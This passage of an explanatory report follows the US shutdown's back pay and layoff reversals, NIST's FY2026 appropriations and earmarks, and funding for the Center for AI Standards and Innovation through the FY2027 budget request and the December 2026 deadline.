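Congress settled the question for this lapse in section 116 of the new law by making agencies' payroll money available for the payments described in the 2019 law and adding that "such payments shall be made". The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told departments the same day that it wanted employees paid as soon as possible. Furloughed NIST staff were therefore owed full pay for the six weeks, whichever reading of the 2019 law was right.

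Section 116 did not change the disputed condition, so an administration could make the same argument in a later shutdown. Congress provided for back pay again after a separate 2026 funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security, according to a summary of Legilist's *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026*. As long as Congress keeps doing this, no one needs to settle whether the 2019 law is enough by itself to require back pay.

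### What happened to the layoffs

Section 120 canceled the shutdown's layoffs by giving "no force or effect" to any reduction in force that an executive agency had proposed, announced or carried out between October 1 and November 12. Agencies had five days to tell affected employees that their notices were withdrawn, and had to restore each person to their September 30 job status with back pay.

The cancellation went further than Judge Illston's order because it covered NIST employees in the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) and the Baldrige program who had received notices, whether or not a union in the case represented them. It also extended to RIFs that agencies had only proposed, so it should have covered people with general notices.

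The cancellation did not cover actions taken before October 1, so it did not help the CAISI employees who had reportedly lost their jobs earlier in the year.

Congress also barred agencies from starting new RIFs through January 30, regardless of how they funded the jobs. The ban would therefore have protected CAISI employees paid with outside money as well as those paid from NIST's annual appropriation. Employees could still leave voluntarily. The full-year CJS law that followed gave weaker protection. Agencies could carry out RIFs if they gave 45 days' advance notice, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

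Reinstating employees did not guarantee that their programs would continue. Congress funded MEP separately in the full-year law, at $175 million, the same as in FY2025. The law barred NIST from reducing the number of active centers and required at least 85% of the money to go directly to the centers. For FY2027, the administration again proposed eliminating the program, along with 89 NIST jobs.

### The full-year budget

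House and Senate negotiators released an agreed CJS bill on January 5, 2026, packaged with two other appropriations bills as H.R. 6938. The House passed the package 397 to 28 on January 8, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15 a week later. President Trump signed it on January 23, seven days before the CR expired.

The table compares the final amounts with the earlier proposals, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The Senate and House columns show the amounts in the bills that each chamber's appropriations committee approved before the shutdown.

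| NIST account ($ millions) | FY2025 | President's request | Senate bill | House bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main research account | 857.2 | 707.2 | 1,006.6 | 980.0 | 1,249.2 |
| Industry programs, including MEP | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction account | 87.8 | 87.8 | 386.0 | 87.8 | 385.9 |
| **Total** | **1,156.9** | **831.9** | **1,604.5** | **1,279.8** | **1,847.1** |

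Earmarks made up almost all of the apparent 60% increase in NIST's total budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, separates the agency's own money from the earmarks for outside projects, which accounted for $405.3 million of the research account and $257.9 million of the construction account. Without the earmarks, NIST's budget grew by 2.3% to $1.18 billion, as Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* also reports.

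That small increase went to buildings. Money for maintenance and major repairs rose by $40.2 million to $128 million, which NIST planned to spend on projects including roofs, chillers and a modernized utility plant at its Maryland campus. The budget for the laboratory programs, which do the agency's research, fell by $13.25 million, or 1.5%, to $843.9 million.

Gates and Szakal said NIST would protect priorities including critical and emerging technologies and cybersecurity, and spread the cut across its other work. AI is one of those technologies, so CAISI was probably protected from the cut.

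These figures don't show that the shutdown caused the cut. Both committees had rejected the President's much deeper cuts before October, and the final law gave the laboratories $136.7 million more than he had requested. The shutdown may have delayed the budget, although Congress often finishes its spending bills late even without a shutdown. NIST learned its full-year total almost four months into the fiscal year.

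Dividing up the money took even longer. Agencies had to send Congress a spending plan by March 9, 45 days after the law's enactment. On March 27, almost halfway through the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal listed NIST's plan as still under review in the executive branch.

### How much was for CAISI

A figure of $55 million for CAISI has circulated online, but that was the minimum for all of NIST's AI work. It comes from the explanatory statement, a document that accompanies an appropriations law and tells agencies in more detail how to divide their money. The passages quoted by Federal Budget IQ set two separate amounts:

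- **NIST's AI research and measurement science:** "no less than $55,000,000"
- **Expanding that work through CAISI:** "up to $10,000,000"

Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI. It allowed "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI, so CAISI was not guaranteed any particular share.

The ceiling dated from the FY2024 explanatory statement, and Congress had carried it into FY2025. According to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group, it let NIST use up to $10 million a year to set up and run the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. So CAISI had the same ceiling for a third year, although the AI Action Plan had given it more to do in July 2025.

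Later budget documents suggest that CAISI received the full $10 million, or close to it. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a July hearing, says that a requested increase of $16.053 million would bring CAISI's total budget to $27 million in FY2027, which implies about $10.9 million in FY2026. The paper puts NIST's FY2026 funding for AI at $56 million.

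That is slightly more than the ceiling, but there is a possible explanation. The request also adds $0.947 million in "adjustments" to NIST's existing AI funding. If all of that was for CAISI, the numbers match exactly:

$10 million + $0.947 million + $16.053 million = $27 million

The background paper does not say how NIST would divide the adjustments, so this is an inference.

On these figures, CAISI received less than a fifth of NIST's AI money and about 0.5% of NIST's total budget. In coverage collected on FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, says CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources.

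### The lapses that missed NIST

When the CR expired after January 30, Congress had finished only six of the 12 appropriations bills, and funding lapsed for departments covered by the other six. Commerce already had full-year funding through September 30, so NIST had no reason to furlough anyone.

Congress ended that lapse in early February by passing five more bills. That left only the Homeland Security bill outstanding, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. Funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed again on February 14, but neither lapse affected NIST's funding.

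CAISI may still have been affected indirectly. It works with the defense and homeland security agencies, whose full-year bills were among the last to pass, so CAISI testers who were being paid could have been waiting for furloughed colleagues at those agencies. There is no public record of a CAISI project that stopped for this reason.

NIST stayed open this time, unlike in October, because Congress had passed the CJS bill in its January package. If negotiators had left that bill for the next package, NIST would have had to begin another shutdown on January 31. Congress had not given CAISI any special protection or decided that testing AI models was too important to interrupt.

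### Back on a stopgap

The protection lasted only until the end of the fiscal year. For FY2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the President requested $853.9 million for NIST, less than half of the FY2026 total. Much of the reduction would come from dropping the earmarks, but the research account would also fall to $729.2 million, about 14% below what the laboratories received in FY2026.

CAISI was one of the few parts of NIST that the administration wanted to expand. The request would raise its budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for more evaluations of the abilities, weaknesses and national security risks of American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, including work on AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also support 34 new AI positions at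 NIST, but it would cut funding for the agency's quantum work by $28 million and for its biotechnology work by $19 million.

Congress has not enacted any of this. In an April letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, supporters of NIST's AI programs asked House appropriators to fund the programs fully. The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 CJS bill on May 13 by 32 to 28. The timeline in fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* shows no vote by the full House and no action in the Senate.

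Congress avoided an October lapse in funding this time by acting a month early. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reports that the House cleared a continuing resolution on September 1. President Trump signed it the next day, and it funds agencies through December 11.

On November 30, lawmakers returned from their Thanksgiving break with a few working days left before that deadline. Neither chamber had finished its work on the 12 full-year bills, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Another CR was the most likely outcome. The administration had reportedly suggested extending funding through March 31, while some Democrats preferred a date in February. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said he had not heard anyone talk about completing the full-year bills at that stage.

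Another CR would keep NIST open but would probably delay CAISI's expansion. At the FY2026 rate, the center would have about $10 million a year instead of $27 million. If Congress passes nothing by December 11, NIST's funding will lapse as it did on October 1, 2025, because no full-year CJS law will be in place.
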